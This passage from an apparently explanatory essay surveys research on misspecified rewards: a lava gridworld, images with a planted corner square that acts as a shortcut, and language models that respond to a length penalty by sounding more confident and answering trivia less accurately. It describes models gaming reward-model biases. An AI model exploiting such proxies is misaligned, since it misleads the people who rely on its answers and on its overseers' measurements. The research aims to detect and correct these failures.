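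Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot crossing a grid. The designer's training map had dirt, grass and a target, and the test maps also had lava on 5% of the squares. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove over the lava. The new method greatly reduced this, and it also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for lava. In a harder version, where the robot received only 50 raw numbers per square and no feature for lava, the method still worked well if the designer's reward was a linear function of those numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first assigned every square to a known terrain. The classifier could easily mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The new method did worse because it had to infer the reward from behaviour planned on the classified terrain, which is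 not a linear function of the raw numbers.

Worst-case planning has the same drawback here as in an ensemble. The robot also avoids the yellow tree, because it could be worth anything from 0 to 12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold too, and they expect a better solution to depend on asking the designer follow-up questions. Their method can show the robot which question to ask, but only if the right concept is among those the robot considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the robot's concepts need not be the ones the designer used, so the company could write a rule about colour while the robot also considers softness.

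In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot infers the true reward from all of them. Each reward is easier to write because it only has to work in its own environment. In the company's case, a second reward, written for an orchard with red unripe fruit, would let the robot distinguish ripeness from redness, because no reward that works there can give points for redness alone. A reward for another orchard like the first would not show this difference.

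### Training pairs that differ in one cue

Engineers can also create the disputed cases themselves. If a reward model favours long answers, an engineer could write two answers of equal quality but different lengths and label the pair a tie. Under the usual formula for learning from comparisons, a tie is the expected result only when the two scores are equal, so the pair trains the model to ignore length. But it is hard to lengthen an answer without changing its content.

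Zhang and colleagues tested the principle on pictures, where they could control the cue exactly. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, and in a later stage of training they added a faint square to the corner of every car picture. They then added the square to 9,000 test pictures of things other than cars. This changed the network's answer for 33.5% of the pictures, compared with 1.2% before the square appeared in training.

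To correct this, they continued training with a small set of extra pictures. Half showed other objects with the square added and their true labels kept, and half showed cars without the square. A matched control used the same pictures and labels but left the square off the other objects, and a second control used random pictures. In all three versions, they also replayed ordinary training pictures. The table shows how often the square still changed the network's answer after this training.

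| Extra pictures | With the square on other objects | Same pictures without the square | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 24.7% | 25.1% |
| 50 | 10.1% | 24.8% | 24.3% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 25.7% | 25.4% |

Adding more counterexamples kept reducing the error, but ordinary pictures beyond the first ten made no difference. With 50 counterexamples, the network's accuracy on cars also rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The ordinary pictures helped somewhat, probably because even they show that a car need not have the square. At 50 pictures, the counterexamples worked better in all five training runs, and the same updates did no evident harm to networks that had never learned the shortcut.

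Zhang and colleagues also ran an automated search for the best options in a made-up five-dimensional space. After 332 observations, the program rated a broad region A above a narrow region B, although B's true average was higher (0.73 against 0.67). Ten more observations at random places corrected the ranking in none of 19 runs. One observation near B corrected it in 13 runs, and five corrected it in all 19. When they repeated the test with the same 332 observations but made A the better region, no added observation overturned the correct ranking. This experiment is weaker evidence about proxy concepts, because the program was wrong for lack of data about B rather than because two cues coincided. The program's predictions elsewhere also did not improve correspondingly when its ranking improved.

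### When removing one cue strengthens another

A reward model may rely on several unintended cues, and correcting one can lead a language model to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a length penalty. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter language models against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four models at each of three values of λ.

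| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that stated confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so someone using only that test would have seen no harm from the penalty. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes. The paper's explanation is that expressing doubt takes words, while reward models give confident answers higher scores. But confidence rose by only four points while trivia accuracy fell by fifteen, so some of the lost accuracy may have come directly from having fewer words.

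A simple model shows how removing one cue can strengthen another whose weight stays the same. Describe each answer by its length and its confidence, and suppose that in the original language model these follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. Let the reward be w·φ, where φ lists the two features and w their weights. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(w·φ/β), which shifts the average features by

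$$\Delta=\frac{\Sigma\,w}{\beta}$$

Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1, both weights and β are 1, and the correlation is −0.5 because longer answers express more doubt. Training then raises length and confidence by 0.5 each. If an engineer removes the weight on length, training lowers length by 0.5 and raises confidence by 1, twice as much as before. If the correlation were +0.5, the same edit would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1.

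The outcome therefore depends on the language model as well as the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this more generally by constructing four original language models for which the same edit to the same reward model succeeds, succeeds with a side effect on another cue, shifts the problem to another cue, or overcorrects. Any test on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in all four cases, even if the tester knows every answer's true value. The paper recommends testing an edited reward model by best-of-N or a short training run with at least two language models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. These tests can still miss a shift to an unmeasured cue.

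The paper surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. The researchers retested two of the methods on five reward models. One method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of prompts. But best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, and among those the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length bias. With one reward model, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points. The other method, Fein and colleagues' removal of a direction from the network, still improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

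### Finding the right distinction, and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues knew about the square because they had added it themselves. Their method needs both a suspected error and an independent source of truth, and they say it does not discover unknown errors. Training pairs that differ in one cue require the same knowledge. Once a fault is identified, it can be easy to repair, as it was when researchers corrected the halved positions in the Wall data.

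Random variation requires less insight, since an engineer who moves the coin around in CoinRun need not suspect that the agent is heading for the wall. Lee and colleagues' method goes further by using the heads to find distinctions, though only those that the network can learn and the unlabelled data contain. People may have trouble saying what a head has learned, but they only need to label the examples on which the heads disagree.

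*Patterning in Practice* (2026), which aims to remove biases from reward models, starts from a chosen quantity and works back to the training data. A *susceptibility* measures how much the average of some quantity φ, taken over networks that fit the data, would change after a slight change in the training distribution. For a reward model trained on comparisons, it is

$$\chi(\phi)=\int q'(x,y^+,y^-)\;\chi_{x y^+ y^-}(\phi)\;dx\,dy^+\,dy^-$$

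where x is a prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and q′ the changed distribution. Each comparison has its own susceptibility, so an engineer can estimate the effect of any small reweighting by adding up the contributions. This could show which comparisons encourage a bias and which counteract it. But the engineer must first choose a φ that captures the bias. Reweighting also cannot help if every comparison fits both concepts, as every basket from the training orchard does.

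The number of labels needed depends mostly on how well someone chooses what to label. In the new orchard, 5% of plans lead to the unripe tree. A company that labelled plans at random would need 59 labels for a 95% chance of including one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁹), but one label would be enough if two heads had already disagreed about the tree. The number grows slowly with more candidate concepts, because a reliable yes-or-no label can rule out up to half of them. Ten well-chosen labels could in principle pick one concept out of a thousand. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels to choose between two heads, and Zhang and colleagues' main comparison used 50 pictures. Both studies used image classifiers, and these figures leave out the work of collecting unlabelled data or discovering the cue. Judging a long answer from a language model also takes much more work than recognising a bird in a picture.

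All of these calculations assume the new labels are right. If the company's raters judge ripeness by colour, Lee and colleagues' method will select the head that counts red fruit, however many labels the raters provide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model has a similar weakness, since it assumes designers make independent mistakes and does not allow for systematic ones. To get labels that don't depend on colour, the company would have to cut the fruit open or measure its sugar.
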